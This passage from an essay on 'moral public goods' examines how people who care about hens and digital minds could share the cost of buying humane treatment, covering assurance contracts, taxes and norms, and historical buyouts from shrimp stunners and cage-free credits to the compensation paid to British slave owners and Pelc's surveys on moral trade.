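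This works only if extortionists believe the altruist cares about the stone. People can't usually acquire a new concern by deciding to, though someone might be able to build an AI system that has one and whose design others can inspect. The altruist must also respond to threats against the stone much as it would to threats against the hens. If the altruist gives in more readily, it attracts more threats, and if it gives in less readily, extortionists have a reason to threaten hens again. Even a successful surrogate goal wouldn't stop extortionists from taking the altruist's money, or help hens on farms whose owners threaten nobody but keep cages because they expect someone to pay them to remove the cages.

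## How those who care would share the bill

In the base example, one altruist pays for humane treatment everywhere because nobody else will. If ten of the 1,000 holders were altruists, they could split the bill of about 10 units and pay about 1 unit each. But everyone who cares about hens benefits when a hen gets out of a cage, whoever paid for it, so each of the ten would do best if the other nine covered the cost.

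Suppose each altruist would spend up to 20 units to secure humane treatment everywhere, and must decide, without consulting the others, whether to pay the full cost of 10 units. A lone altruist pays. With two, if both follow the same strategy, each pays half the time, and the chance that somebody pays is 75 percent. With ten, each pays about 7 percent of the time, and the chance that somebody pays falls to 54 percent. Real altruists could talk to each other, and ten rich people would probably manage to raise 10 units. Raising the money is harder when there are thousands of altruists and none would pay the full cost alone.

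In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman described the same problem in the relief of poverty: "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". People might all be willing to give if everyone else did, but not without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one.

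Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, turned this into a theory of taxation. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year and Jeff earns $3,000. Mutt is happier when Jeff has more, so a gift from Mutt can leave both better off, and he would probably make it voluntarily. If there are many people like Mutt, each may wait for the others to give. Hochman and Rodgers suggest this may be why people have a government, through which they can compel themselves to give.

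The name "moral public good" comes from Paul Christiano, who was arguing against David Friedman. Forethought finds this ironic because David had overlooked the problem that his father, Milton Friedman, had described.

### Many who care slightly

Forethought extends the example of the galaxy owner to a million people. Each owns one galaxy and values a galaxy of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations, so, acting alone, they all choose copies. If they all agree to build civilisations instead, each person gives up one galaxy of copies and gets a million galaxies of civilisations, which are together worth a thousand times as much to them.

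Something similar could happen in the world of 1,000 holders even without a devoted altruist. Suppose each holder would give up 0.0001 units to have one holder's farms and servers reformed, whether its own or somebody else's. Reform costs each holder 0.01 units, a hundred times as much, so nobody reforms alone. If all 1,000 reform together, each pays 0.01 units for something it values at 0.1. But a holder who stays out while the other 999 reform gets nearly all of that 0.1 for nothing.

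More generally, let w be the fraction of its budget that each holder would give up to have every being treated well, and c the fraction that treating its own beings humanely would use. With N equally rich holders who each control the same number of beings, a holder reforms alone only if w is greater than Nc, but joint reform benefits every holder whenever w is greater than c. In the example, w is 0.1 percent and c is 0.01 percent, so a holder would reform alone only if w were a hundred times higher.

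The argument's first premise, that at least one altruist holds resources, may therefore be stronger than necessary. Devoted altruists could be as rare as one person in a million, but the Sentience Institute poll suggests that mild dislike of cruelty is common. Similarly, Waldmann (2007) argues in *The Simple Analytics of Progressive Income Redistribution* that redistribution to relieve poverty can leave everyone better off even if people care about strangers only a hundred-thousandth as much as about themselves. Forethought concludes that how selfish people are may matter less than whether they share any moral goals, and which ones.

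The less each person cares, the more people have to take part. If they value copies of themselves five billion times as much as civilisations, the deal needs at least five billion people. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible.

Sharing a bill can also bring larger gains than the trades between galaxy owners described earlier, because a shared good only has to be something that everyone values a little. When two people with linear preferences each adjust their own galaxy to please the other, each can at most double what they get. A hundredfold gain from such trades would require something that suited a hundred different value systems almost perfectly, and Forethought doubts that this usually exists.

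### Contracts that take effect if enough people sign

In an assurance contract, people agree to pay only if enough others agree too. Forethought models one for 1,000 people with the same proportions as the farm example, so each dollar spent on the shared good is worth one cent to each person. If at least 900 people sign, each signer pays $1 and $900 goes to the shared good. If fewer sign, nobody pays. For simplicity, Forethought treats anything beyond $900 as wasted. When the contract takes effect, each signer gains a net $8 and each free-rider gains $9.

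If everyone else is sure to sign, a person does better by staying out. Forethought therefore looks for a probability of signing, p, at which people who all use it gain as much on average by signing as by not signing. A signature is worth $8 to the signer if exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign, because it then makes the difference. If 900 or more of the others sign, it only costs the signer $1. With X as the number of others who sign, the two balance when

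8 × Pr(X = 899) = Pr(X ≥ 900)

Forethought's appendix draws X from 899 other people, so X could never reach 900. The appendix's general formula gives 999 instead. With 999, p is about 89.5 percent and the contract has about a 33 percent chance of taking effect. Both figures match the appendix's results, so 899 seems to be only a misprint.

For 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1 percent of private spending, Forethought reports a 99 percent chance of success. If they value it at 0.001 percent, the reported chance is 0.001 percent. The formula gives about 0.1 percent here, so the reported figure may be a probability of 0.001 mislabeled as a percentage. Either way, the contract nearly always fails at the lower valuation, even though it would give each person a $900 benefit for $1.

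It fails because one signature rarely matters. Among 100 million people, the number who sign typically varies by about 3,000, so the chance that one person's signature is decisive is at most about 1 in 7,500. At those odds, a $900 benefit is worth at most about 12 cents. At a valuation of 0.1 percent, the benefit rises to $90,000, and the chance of gaining it is worth at most about $12.

For a given valuation, Forethought's contract works better in larger populations, because each extra person adds another dollar's worth of something everyone wants. But once humane treatment reaches every farm and server, there is no more protection to buy, and extra contributors only split the same bill into smaller shares. Suppose each holder of power values full protection at ten times its own share of the bill, and 90 percent of holders have to sign. The chance of success is then over 80 percent with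 100 holders, 33 percent with 1,000 and well below 1 percent with 10,000. Dividing power more widely makes it more likely that some holders care, but it can also make it harder for those holders to fund protection together.

These figures assume that everyone signs with the same probability. If 900 particular holders know that the contract will fail if any one of them refuses, all 900 have reason to sign, while the other 100 benefit without paying. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) note that efficient outcomes can be stable in this way when the shared good is all-or-nothing, but that full participation is not stable in a model where people can buy more or less of it. Humane treatment is usually adopted farm by farm, so it is closer to the second case. The holders would also have to agree on which 100 don't pay.

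If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, nobody can hope to benefit without paying, but a single refusal defeats it, just as when every seller must sign. Ten devoted altruists who are each 99 percent likely to sign would still succeed 90 percent of the time. A unanimous contract may therefore suit a few altruists who want to divide a bill, but not a large population whose members care only slightly.

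### Bonuses, matching funds and norms

A dominant assurance contract also pays everyone who signed if the contract fails. Forethought expects this to help only a little, because people hold back mainly in the hope that the contract will succeed without them, and the payment doesn't remove that incentive. The payments also have to be small, since an organiser with a lot of money could spend it directly on the shared good.

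Adding a payment of 10 cents per $1 pledged, due if the contract fails, to Forethought's model raises the chance of success from 33 to about 42 percent for the 1,000 people, and from about 0.1 to 16 percent for the 100 million people with the lowest valuation. This is a bigger improvement than Forethought's comments suggest, but the organiser would owe about $9 million each time the contract failed. A rich altruist might still accept those terms, since an average payout of about $7.6 million would buy a 16 percent chance of raising $90 million.

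Quadratic funding uses a central fund to top up donations and favours causes with many small donors. Each cause's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. If 100 people give $1 each, the cause gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the central fund. Forethought points out that it isn't clear where this money would come from without a government that can tax people.

In *Distributed public goods provision*, Christiano (2020) proposes a norm that each person contribute 100 times what they would gain if the shared good received 1 percent more funding. Suppose total funding is G and one more unit of it is worth b to a particular person. An extra 1 percent is then worth 0.01Gb to them, so under the norm they contribute Gb. Everyone's contributions add up to G only if their values of b add up to 1. At that point, one more unit of funding is worth one unit to the group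 as a whole, so the group has no reason to spend more or less.

According to Christiano, newcomers who ignore the norm can't make the original community worse off. But they can benefit from other people's contributions, so the norm needs support. Forethought thinks social pressure probably works best in communities of up to a few hundred or a few thousand, and warns that norms can set the wrong amounts and are hard to renegotiate. A world of 1,000 holders might be small enough for social pressure to work, if they care what the others think of them.

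Economists have designed many procedures that produce an efficient amount of a shared good. In *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, Saijo and Yamato object that earlier designs assumed everyone must take part. Forethought summarises their later paper, *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* (2009), as showing that no voluntary procedure can guarantee that everyone contributes to a good from which nobody can be excluded, although the proof covers only some single-round procedures.

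Some people may pay for a shared good even when others free-ride. *Contributing or Free-Riding?* (Furusawa and Konishi, 2010) presents a model in which there is always a stable group of contributors, but it usually provides less of the good than would be best for everyone. For hens, this might mean that a group of altruists pays to get the birds on some farms out of cages, while those on other farms stay caged.

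Repeated payments might work better. Forethought has spent less time on procedures with several rounds, in which people can see who paid before, but thinks some may work. Humane treatment has to continue from year to year, so ten altruists could each agree to pay for as long as the other nine did. But if one stopped, the rest would have to either cover the missing share or let farmers put hens back in cages. An altruist who cares a lot about hens may find it hard to convince the others that she would stop paying if they did.

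### Changing one's values to avoid paying

Advanced technology might let people avoid paying their share by changing what they want. Forethought imagines a skilled organiser who knows everyone's preferences and offers each person who cares a deal they would be foolish to refuse. Someone who expects such an offer could modify themselves to stop caring. They would then refuse any deal that cost them money, so the organiser would leave them out, and those who still cared would pay for what that person used to want. Everyone who cares has the same incentive, so they might all stop caring, leaving the organiser nobody to make a deal with.

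The organiser could promise in advance to go ahead only if everyone who had ever cared took part. Someone who stopped caring would then wreck the deal instead of getting a free ride. But the organiser would have to verify how people's values had changed. Each side would also have a reason to commit before the other, because a person who committed first could leave the organiser to choose between a deal without them and no deal.

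Paying indifferent holders for protection gives holders who care a little a stronger reason to stop caring, or to pretend they have. In the base example, the altruist pays an indifferent holder slightly more than 0.01 units for humane treatment, whereas a holder who cares a little could be asked to contribute 0.01 units. Pretending not to care would be easier than changing one's values, but it may not fool anyone who can inspect a holder's mind. If holders really stop caring, the hens lose whatever goodwill those holders had.

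### One ruler or many

Forethought compares three ways of running a world with $100 trillion: one person controls everything, ten billion people share it equally but can't coordinate, or they share it equally and can. People spend money on ordinary comforts, copies of themselves and a shared good. Each person's satisfaction is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

where x is their spending on comforts, y is their spending on copies and g is everyone's total spending on the shared good.

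The single ruler spends $400 on comforts and the rest on copies, because after the first $400, another dollar of comforts adds less satisfaction than the 0.025 that a dollar of copies adds. If ten billion people have $10,000 each and can't coordinate, they each do the same, so the shared good again gets nothing. If they coordinate, everyone gives a dollar when one person does, and the resulting $10 billion adds 0.05 to each person's satisfaction. This is more than copies add, so each person keeps $100 for comforts and gives the rest to the shared good, for a total of $99 trillion.

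In that example, one ruler is no better than many people who can't coordinate. The ruler does better if people's desire for more private goods weakens as they get more of them. Forethought models satisfaction as xᵃ + kgᵇ, where x is now all private spending, a and b are between 0 and 1, and k measures how much people care about the shared good. In every such case, holders who can't coordinate spend the least on the shared good, one ruler spends more, and holders who coordinate spend the most.

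The calculation is simple if a and b are both one half. The table gives the ratio of shared to private spending for N equally rich holders, and the resulting share of all wealth when N is 1,000 and k is 0.1.

| Who decides | Ratio of shared to private spending | Share of wealth spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|
| Many holders who can't coordinate | k²/N | 0.001% |
| One ruler | k² | 1% |
| Many holders who coordinate | k²N | 91% |

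A ruler with all the wealth can spare more for other things than a holder with a thousandth of it, because the ruler has satisfied more private wants. If 1,000 such holders coordinate their giving, each has less wealth than the ruler, but for every unit one of them gives, each of the others gives one too, for a total of 1,000 units.

If humane treatment for every being costs 0.01 percent of all wealth, either one ruler or coordinated holders would spend enough to provide it. Coordinated holders would give more than one ruler, but the extra money would make no difference. Holders who couldn't coordinate would pay only a tenth of the cost.

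But a ruler pays to protect these beings only if the ruler cares about them, and the table assumes that everyone does. Suppose instead that only ten of the 1,000 holders care, with the same k of 0.1, and the rest are indifferent and sell at cost. If the ten coordinate, they are willing to spend about 91 of their 1,000 units, far more than the 10-unit bill. If they can't coordinate, they spend about 1 unit and protect a tenth of the beings. A single ruler picked at random from the 1,000 would probably be indifferent and pay nothing.

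Forethought also found an exception to its ranking. Suppose everyone wants only a fixed amount for themselves. A single ruler can then give away more than many holders can, because only one person's wants have to be met first. In the world of 1,000 holders with 100 units each, say they all want 90 units for themselves and care so little about the shared good that even a thousandfold return on their gifts wouldn't persuade them to keep less. Together they keep 90,000 units and give 10,000, whether or not they coordinate. A ruler with the same preferences and all 100,000 units keeps 90 and gives 99,910.

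The form of rule also makes no difference to total spending if people always give the same share of their budget. If everyone gives 2 percent, total spending is 2 percent of all resources whether one person holds power or ten billion share it. Forethought thinks a fixed share describes people today fairly well, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity does far more good than they had thought. In a footnote, Forethought explains how such a habit could arise by modelling a person as two agents, one selfish and one moral, who bargain over the budget. The share rises as the person gets richer, though, if the moral agent has linear preferences and the selfish one has diminishing returns.

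Even a lone ruler might act as if others were sharing the bill. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that, in a vast enough universe, many distant decision-makers reason as you do, so your choice is evidence about theirs. If a ruler spends a dollar on copies of themselves, others are probably doing the same, but the ruler doesn't care about those others' copies. If the ruler spends it on something they all value, the others' matching dollars also go toward something the ruler wants. Free-riding makes no sense on this view, because keeping the money is evidence that the others are keeping theirs. Forethought thinks the effect could be enormous, though its team disagrees about how large. The argument applies only to a ruler who accepts this way of reasoning and already gives the shared good some weight.

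### Taxes and what voters leave out

A government can prevent free-riding by making everyone pay. If it collected 0.01 percent of every budget in the world of 1,000 holders, it would raise the 10 units needed for humane treatment. Forethought regards this as the best approach at present and favours spreading power widely under one government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can tax. It is wary of worlds with millions of independent territories and no way to compel contributions.

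Friedman accepted a similar argument for relieving poverty, though he regretted having to replace voluntary action with compulsion. He saw no way to decide how much to spend except by how much tax most people were willing to impose on themselves.

Small taxes may add nothing if people are already giving. According to *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982), donors cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar that the government transfers from them to the same cause, until they give nothing. If the ten altruists who can't coordinate were giving 1 unit between them and the government took half a unit from them for hens, they would cut their gifts to half a unit, and the hens would still get 1 unit. The hens would gain only once the tax exceeded what the altruists had been giving. Warr adds that the government could also raise the total by changing the incentive to give,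 which it might do by matching donations.

A tax also takes money from people who don't care. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 holders value full protection at 0.05 units each and the other 400 place no value on it. A tax of 0.01 units each passes by 600 votes to 400. Each supporter gains 0.04 units, and each opponent loses 0.01. Exempting the opponents would avoid this loss, but everyone would then have a reason to claim indifference. Hochman and Rodgers avoid the problem in their calculations by assuming that everyone has the same tastes, which they admit is unrealistic. Kuehn (2022) recounts in *The Hardest of All the Problems* that their colleague James Buchanan at first made an even broader case for redistribution, but had largely rejected that approach by the mid-1970s.

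If only 400 holders value protection at 0.05 units each, the tax fails, even though protection is worth 20 units to them together and costs 10. The 400 would have to go back to voluntary contracts while still paying taxes for whatever the other 600 prefer. A majority can put them in this position without banning anything or wishing the hens harm.

Friedman worried that because poor people can vote, a majority might tax an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no remedy except the electorate's self-restraint and goodwill. Animals and digital minds can't vote, so they face the opposite risk, that taxpayers will give them too little. Voters might pay for better treatment of dogs, or of a digital friend that talks about its day, and never think of fish or of a program that schedules deliveries.

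Voters may also prefer to cooperate with people like themselves. Forethought describes a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone. If there are ten billion people in the world and one billion of them are fellow nationalists, the nationalist gains ten times as much by cooperating with the smaller group. Similarly, people who care a little about all minds but much more about human-like ones might agree to fill galaxies with happy humans and spend nothing on other minds. Forethought adds that a group could even coordinate to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than its members spending the money on themselves.

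In a multipolar world, nobody can tax a holder that is strong enough to refuse. A state could tax its own citizens to reform its own farms and servers, but it would have to persuade other states and powerful AI systems to do the same. A treaty between them would be another voluntary contract, and each could hope to stay out while the rest paid. Ten governments might reach an agreement more easily than ten billion people could, since each government would know that the others would notice if it stayed out, and that the treaty might then fail.

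## Protection that has been bought so far

Governments, and companies under public pressure, have made most of the payments for better treatment of unrepresented beings. Private donors have made a few, and the one most like the altruist's offer in the base example was for better treatment of shrimps.

### Free machines for shrimp farmers

Farmed shrimps often die by suffocation or in icy water. The charity Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers electrical stunners, which are meant to knock the animals out before they are killed. Under its early terms, the charity bought a producer's first stunner if the producer promised to stun at least 100 million shrimps a year. It once counted 17 promised stunners, covering about 3.3 billion shrimps a year. It has since signed its 30th agreement, according to SeafoodSource's *UK nonprofit ensuring viability of shrimp welfare commitments through electrical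 stunner agreements*.

Animal Charity Evaluators' *Shrimp Welfare Project* estimates that the scheme spares 10,000 animals a worse death per dollar, though it calls the uncertainty very high. At that rate, sparing 3.3 billion shrimps would cost about $330,000. The producers get a machine, training and technical help, with no profit on top. This is good evidence that some reforms are cheap and that some indifferent sellers will adopt them if someone covers roughly the cost. But the purchase changes only how the shrimps die, which may be the cheapest part of their treatment to improve.

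It is less clear whether the producers would have changed anyway. All 11 of Britain's major supermarkets now have deadlines for shrimp welfare, so a producer who wants to sell to them may soon need a stunner, whoever pays for it. The charity says its deals with producers helped persuade seven retailers to require stunning, so it may have created some of this demand itself. The supermarkets also give producers a reason to keep using the machines, but the scheme only began around 2022, so nobody knows how long the change will last.

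### Cage-free credits

Many food companies have promised to stop using eggs from caged hens, but some can't find enough cage-free eggs in Asia. In October 2020, Global Food Partners, a consulting company in Singapore, began a scheme that lets them pay for cage-free farming without buying the eggs. According to Sentient's *Can Egg Credits Crack Asia’s Cage-Free Bottleneck?*, a farmer sells cage-free eggs on the open market as ordinary eggs and gets credits once the scheme's operator has certified the sale. A restaurant that still uses eggs from caged hens buys the credits at a price it negotiates with the farmer.

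Protein Report's *Compass Group India backs cage-free egg transition with credits and training center* describes a purchase of about 4,000 credits, which offset four million caged eggs and sent money to three Indian farms. If a hen lays 300 eggs a year, about 13,000 hens would lay that many eggs in a year. HR Asia's *Global Food Partners' Impact Incentives Program Drives Vietnam’s Largest Transition* reports that the scheme aimed to move a Vietnamese cooperative's 50,000 hens out of cages.

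The price is supposed to cover only the farmer's extra costs. To stop traders from buying credits cheaply and reselling them, only the farmer who earned a credit can sell it, and only to a buyer in the same jurisdiction. These rules limit profiteering, but they don't establish what the farmer would have done without the money. The Humane League's *What Are Cage-Free Impact Incentives* claims that credits pay for cage-free eggs that wouldn't otherwise have existed, but it also says that the money can help a farmer stick with cage-free production. A farmer who had already gone cage-free and then lost a customer could sell credits for hens that would never have been returned to cages. Those credits might keep the farm in business, or they might change nothing.

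Campaigners disagree about what a company may say after buying cage-free credits. The Humane League would let it announce that it has met its cage-free promise partly through credits. Compassion in World Farming forbids that claim in its *Position Note* (2024) and accepts credits only where cage-free eggs are scarce, for at most three years. It will withdraw its support if credits seem to be slowing the supply of real cage-free eggs.

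The buyers are companies rather than altruists in the usual sense. By October 2025 they included the hotel chain Best Western and the restaurant chain PizzaExpress, according to Poultry World's *Groundbreaking sourcing strategy to achieve cage-free commitments* (2025), which reads like publicity for the scheme. They pay because they made public promises, often after campaigns against them, and they can stop paying if they no longer fear for their reputations. Unilever has withdrawn from both the credits and its cage-free commitment, according to a correction in Sentient. The scheme is therefore a fair test of whether sellers will deal at cost, but a poor test of whether a caring minority would keep paying.

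Global Food Partners has asked the public to sponsor Asian egg farmers at $100 or $1,700 each, depending on the level of support. The money goes towards training and similar help, and doesn't guarantee that a fixed number of hens will be freed from cages.

### Paying farms and ranches to close

Conservation groups have also paid some ranchers in the western United States to give up the federal permits that let them graze cattle and sheep on public land. The National Wildlife Federation has done this partly to keep domestic sheep, which can carry pneumonia, away from wild bighorn sheep. As in the argument, private donors are paying willing sellers, but they do so to protect wildlife and habitat, and the cattle can graze elsewhere.

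These deals also show that a buyer can get less than they expected. The government issues grazing permits, and when one rancher leaves, it may give the permit to another. The Grand Canyon Trust, a conservation group, paid ranchers to leave parts of the Grand Staircase-Escalante monument in Utah. In 2002 the Interior Department's chief lawyer concluded that later officials could reopen such land to grazing. Congress has since authorised the permanent retirement of grazing permits in certain places. A bill introduced in 2003 would have allowed this across the country and paid $175 for each month's grazing by a cow and her calf, well above the usual market price, but it didn't pass.

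Governments have closed fur farms for different reasons. Britain banned fur farming in England and Wales from 2003 on grounds of public morality and compensated the owners of the few remaining farms. The ban has lasted, although shops can still import fur from animals farmed abroad. Denmark paid much more, but for public health rather than animal welfare. In November 2020, the government ordered the killing of all the country's mink, 15 million or more, for fear that they would spread a mutated form of the coronavirus. Parliament set aside up to 19 billion kroner (about $3 billion) in compensation. The temporary ban on keeping mink ended after 2022, but very few farmers wanted to start again.

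The Dutch government offered to buy out livestock farmers to reduce nitrogen pollution. Ammonia from manure damages protected nature areas, and in 2019 the country's highest administrative court struck down the system under which farms and builders had been getting permits. In May 2023, the European Commission approved two buyout schemes, worth €1.47 billion in total, for farmers near those areas. One covers up to 100 percent of a farmer's losses from closing, and the other, for the heaviest polluters, covers up to 120 percent. By the end of 2024, more than a thousand farmers had applied.

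The terms of the Dutch buyouts make it hard to replace a closed farm with a new one. Dutch farmers need production rights to keep pigs, poultry or dairy cows, and the total number of rights is limited. The state cancels the rights of the farmers it buys out, and they promise not to start the same business elsewhere in the European Union. Farmers outside the Union can still expand to meet the demand. The animals on the closed farms went to slaughter as usual, so any gain in welfare comes from breeding fewer animals.

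The payments are roughly consistent with the premise about price, at or a little above the seller's loss. But many farmers wanted to keep farming and resented the pressure to leave. In the provincial elections of March 2023, a new farmers' party that opposed forced closures won more votes than any other. Someone who doesn't care how pigs feel may still care a great deal about a family farm, and would ask more than its market value to close it. A payment for better conditions doesn't have to cover that attachment, because the farm stays open.

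### Whale quotas that nobody adopted

In January 2012 the economist Christopher Costello and the ecologists Steven Gaines and Leah Gerber proposed in *Nature* that conservationists should be able to pay to save whales. The International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, would set a sustainable catch and divide it into shares. Gerber writes in *Buying Whales to Save Them* that holders could use or sell their shares, and that both whalers and conservation groups could buy them. Saving Seafood adds that countries would get shares based on their past whaling.

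The prices looked affordable. Pacific Standard's *Saving Whales by Putting a Price on Their Tail?* reports that the proposal put the world's annual profits from commercial whaling at $31 million, and that anti-whaling groups were spending about $25 million a year on their campaigns. Japan, Norway and Iceland together were killing around 1,600 whales a year, so the profit was about $19,000 per whale. By spending their whole budget on shares at that price, the groups could have saved roughly 1,300 whales a year, or four-fifths of the catch. The real price would probably have been higher, since whalers could have bargained for part of the gain.

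Whales also have an advantage over hens here, because a fixed total catch would stop the whalers from replacing a share they had sold.

Conservationists objected that the market would first have to make whaling legal. The commission's ban on commercial whaling had been in force since 1986, and the three countries either rejected it or used loopholes. NRDC's *Putting a Price Tag on Whales Won't Save Them* argued that quotas would reward them for this and attract countries that wanted to hunt but had respected the ban. Cherfas reports in *The price of whales* that Greenpeace called the idea "abhorrent", and suspects that the group was worried about losing the donations that whaling brings in.

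Mongabay's *How much is the life of a whale worth?* (2012) points out that whalers might have refused to sell because they expected buyers to end whaling one quota at a time. Some people in the whaling countries regard the hunt as a national tradition, and $19,000 doesn't compensate them for losing it. The plan also needed the commission's approval, and changing the commission's catch limits takes a three-quarters majority, so a minority of governments on either side could block it. The plan was still a proposal in 2014, when ASU News' *Want to save the whales?* covered it again. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, where the commission's quotas would no longer have bound it.

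The parties had no way to make a deal that each would accept and that outsiders would have to respect, so the premise that failed was probably not the one about cost.

### Paying slave owners

Governments made the largest purchases of better treatment for people without power. Under the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833, Britain paid £20 million to the owners of about 800,000 enslaved people, mostly in the Caribbean, and nothing to the enslaved people themselves. The payment came to roughly £25 per enslaved person, and the total was about 40 percent of the government's annual spending.

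The government first offered the owners a loan of £15 million, then changed it to a gift of £20 million after they protested. The Act also made most of the people it freed work for their former owners as "apprentices", without pay, for about three-quarters of the working week for up to six years, so the owners were compensated partly with the victims' own labour. The apprenticeships ended early, in 1838, after protests against them, and slavery never became legal again in those colonies.

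The US Congress freed the enslaved people of the District of Columbia in April 1862 and paid loyal owners up to an average of $300 per person. Commissioners valued the people with help from a Baltimore slave dealer, and approved payment for just under 3,000 of them.

President Lincoln wanted to make a similar offer to the slave states that had stayed in the Union. He drafted a plan to pay Delaware $719,200, or $400 for each of the state's 1,798 enslaved people. Supporters never introduced it in the legislature because they could see that it would fail. Lincoln calculated that freeing everyone enslaved in the four border states and the District at the same price would cost about $173 million, as much as 87 days of the Civil War. In July 1862 he appealed to the border states' members of Congress, and most of them refused. Some doubted that Congress would ever provide the money, and others thought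 the federal government should not interfere with slavery in a state. Three and a half years later, the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery in Delaware and Kentucky without paying the owners.

Whether consent was required explains the difference better than the price does. Congress governed the District directly and Parliament could legislate for the colonies, so owners there had to free people whatever the terms. Delaware could refuse, and did, although it was offered more than owners in the District were. Many white people in the border states opposed abolition for reasons besides lost profits, including fear of living alongside free Black people as equals.

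These cases are weak evidence about what a private minority could buy. In Britain and the District, the state paid with public money under the same law that banned slavery. Abolitionists first had to win over a majority of lawmakers, and compensation then made the ban easier to pass. Enslaved people also had some power, which hens do not. A large uprising in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not go on.

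### Whether people say they would trade

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the political scientist Pelc asked Americans about a deal like the one Ord suggested for opposing charities. In the first of two experiments, 2,244 people imagined that they had $100 to give to their own side in party politics or the abortion debate, and that they met someone who planned to give $100 to the other side. Pelc asked whether they would agree to each give the money to a charity they both liked instead, such as a children's hospital. Of those asked about party politics, 86 percent said yes, as did 73 percent of those asked about abortion.

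The second experiment made the trade less attractive. It took place in the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, included only Democrats and Republicans, 2,139 in all, and replaced the hospital with public parks. Just over 83 percent still agreed, including 78 percent of strong partisans and 88 percent of moderates. Telling people that their opponent was strongly committed made no clear difference, even though getting such a person to stop donating should be worth more.

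In Pelc's model, each person values a dollar to their own side at γ, a dollar to the other side at −γ, and a dollar to the shared charity at α. With no deal, the two donations cancel out and each person gets 0. If both keep the deal, each gets 200α. If one cheats, the cheater gets 100γ + 100α and the other gets 100α − 100γ.

If γ is 1 and α is 0.3, keeping the deal is worth 60 to each person, cheating is worth 130, and being cheated is worth −70. Whenever γ is greater than α, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In this model, a kept deal is worth 200α to both a fanatic and a moderate. Stronger feelings only increase the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated.

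The answers about people's main worry fit this fairly well. In the first experiment, each group had 1,122 people:

| Main reason to think twice | Party politics | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| I don't trust Taylor to keep the deal | 305 | 256 |
| People shouldn't make deals about political or moral beliefs | 160 | 189 |
| My side uses donations better | 136 | 155 |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 44 | 140 |
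| None of these | 477 | 382 |

Distrust was the most common specific worry on both subjects. But on abortion, more people (329) raised either of the two moral objections than raised distrust. Animal protection might be more like abortion than party politics here, since people on one side think the other side is doing serious harm.

Opposing sides often have reason to give to a shared charity instead of their own campaigns, even if each thinks its own donations work better. Ord supposes that each side thinks its campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each side then values $1,000 for each campaign the same as $500 for its own alone. It should prefer that the $2,000 go to a shared charity if it thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for its own campaign.

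Before hearing about the deal, half the people in Pelc's first experiment read that members of Congress trade votes. This made them less willing to accept the deal. Pelc had expected the opposite, because the comparison was meant to make such deals seem normal. The effect was strongest in people who judged actions more by duties than by results, and it disappeared in those who judged more by results. The comparison may have reminded people that they disapprove of political bargaining.

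Trading didn't clearly make people like their opponents better. In the second experiment, hearing that the other person had accepted the deal raised political tolerance slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Pelc is more hopeful in the summary of a conference version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, writing that trading may itself reduce polarisation.

All these trades were imaginary, so people gave up nothing by agreeing to them. In addition, neither party personally received any money. It is harder to accept that someone who does harm should profit from stopping, as a farmer does when an altruist pays for the cages to be opened.

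### Why there are so few trades

If over 80 percent of people would accept a moral trade, real ones seem surprisingly rare, partly because some are so familiar that nobody calls them moral trades. Ord suggests that employing people at a charity could count, because donors pay the staff to do good they wouldn't otherwise have done. Conservation groups and governments also often pay to protect land. Pelc counts more than 140 deals since 1987 in which a country agreed to protect nature in return for a reduction in its debt. In the first, Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivian debt at a discount, and Bolivia agreed to protect areas of the Amazon.

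Most other moral trades have no market. Buyers have to find a seller, agree on terms and check the result, and for a small deal this can cost more than the deal is worth. In 2012 a law professor in California planned a website, RePledge, to match Democratic and Republican donors so that both would give to charity instead. The Federal Election Commission allowed it, but the site needed about $2 million, mostly for handling credit card payments, and never opened. *Questions about animal welfare markets* asks whether anyone could set up a market where people buy improvements for animals directly. The egg scheme comes fairly close, but it was built for food companies.

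When buyers don't trust producers to keep a deal, inspections add to its cost. The stunner deals reduce the need for inspections because the buyer gives the producer a machine that is useful only for the agreed purpose.

Many people also object to paying wrongdoers at all. When American abolitionists founded a national society in 1833, its declaration said that any compensation should go to the enslaved, not to slave owners, because the owners had no right to what they were selling and paying them would treat a person as property. In 1846, supporters in Britain paid about £150 for the legal freedom of Frederick Douglass, a famous speaker who had escaped slavery in Maryland. Some abolitionists condemned the purchase as an admission that his owner had a right to him. Douglass argued that paying a robber to return what is already yours doesn't concede that the robber owned it, and that without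 legal freedom he could have been seized on his return to America.

His case was unusually clear because the person the deal protected could approve of it. A hen can't tell us whether she minds her owner being paid. An altruist who refuses to pay on principle puts moral purity ahead of the hen's welfare. Someone who thinks payment would encourage more caging has a better reason to refuse.

The fear that payment concedes a right to do harm is partly practical. Suppose campaigners think there is a 30 percent chance of a law that frees every caged hen in a country, and they could pay farmers to free 2 percent of the hens now. If the payments didn't affect the law's chances, they would be a gain. But if farmers and politicians came to see payment as the normal price of humane treatment, a law without compensation might become less likely. If its chances fell from 30 percent to below about 28.6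 percent, the loss would outweigh the benefit to the 2 percent, assuming freedom now and freedom later are equally good. NRDC made this kind of argument about whales, since a ban already existed and a market would have weakened it. In Britain in 1833, however, payment helped the ban on slavery to pass, so a buyer can't assume that payments and laws work against each other.

### What advanced AI might change

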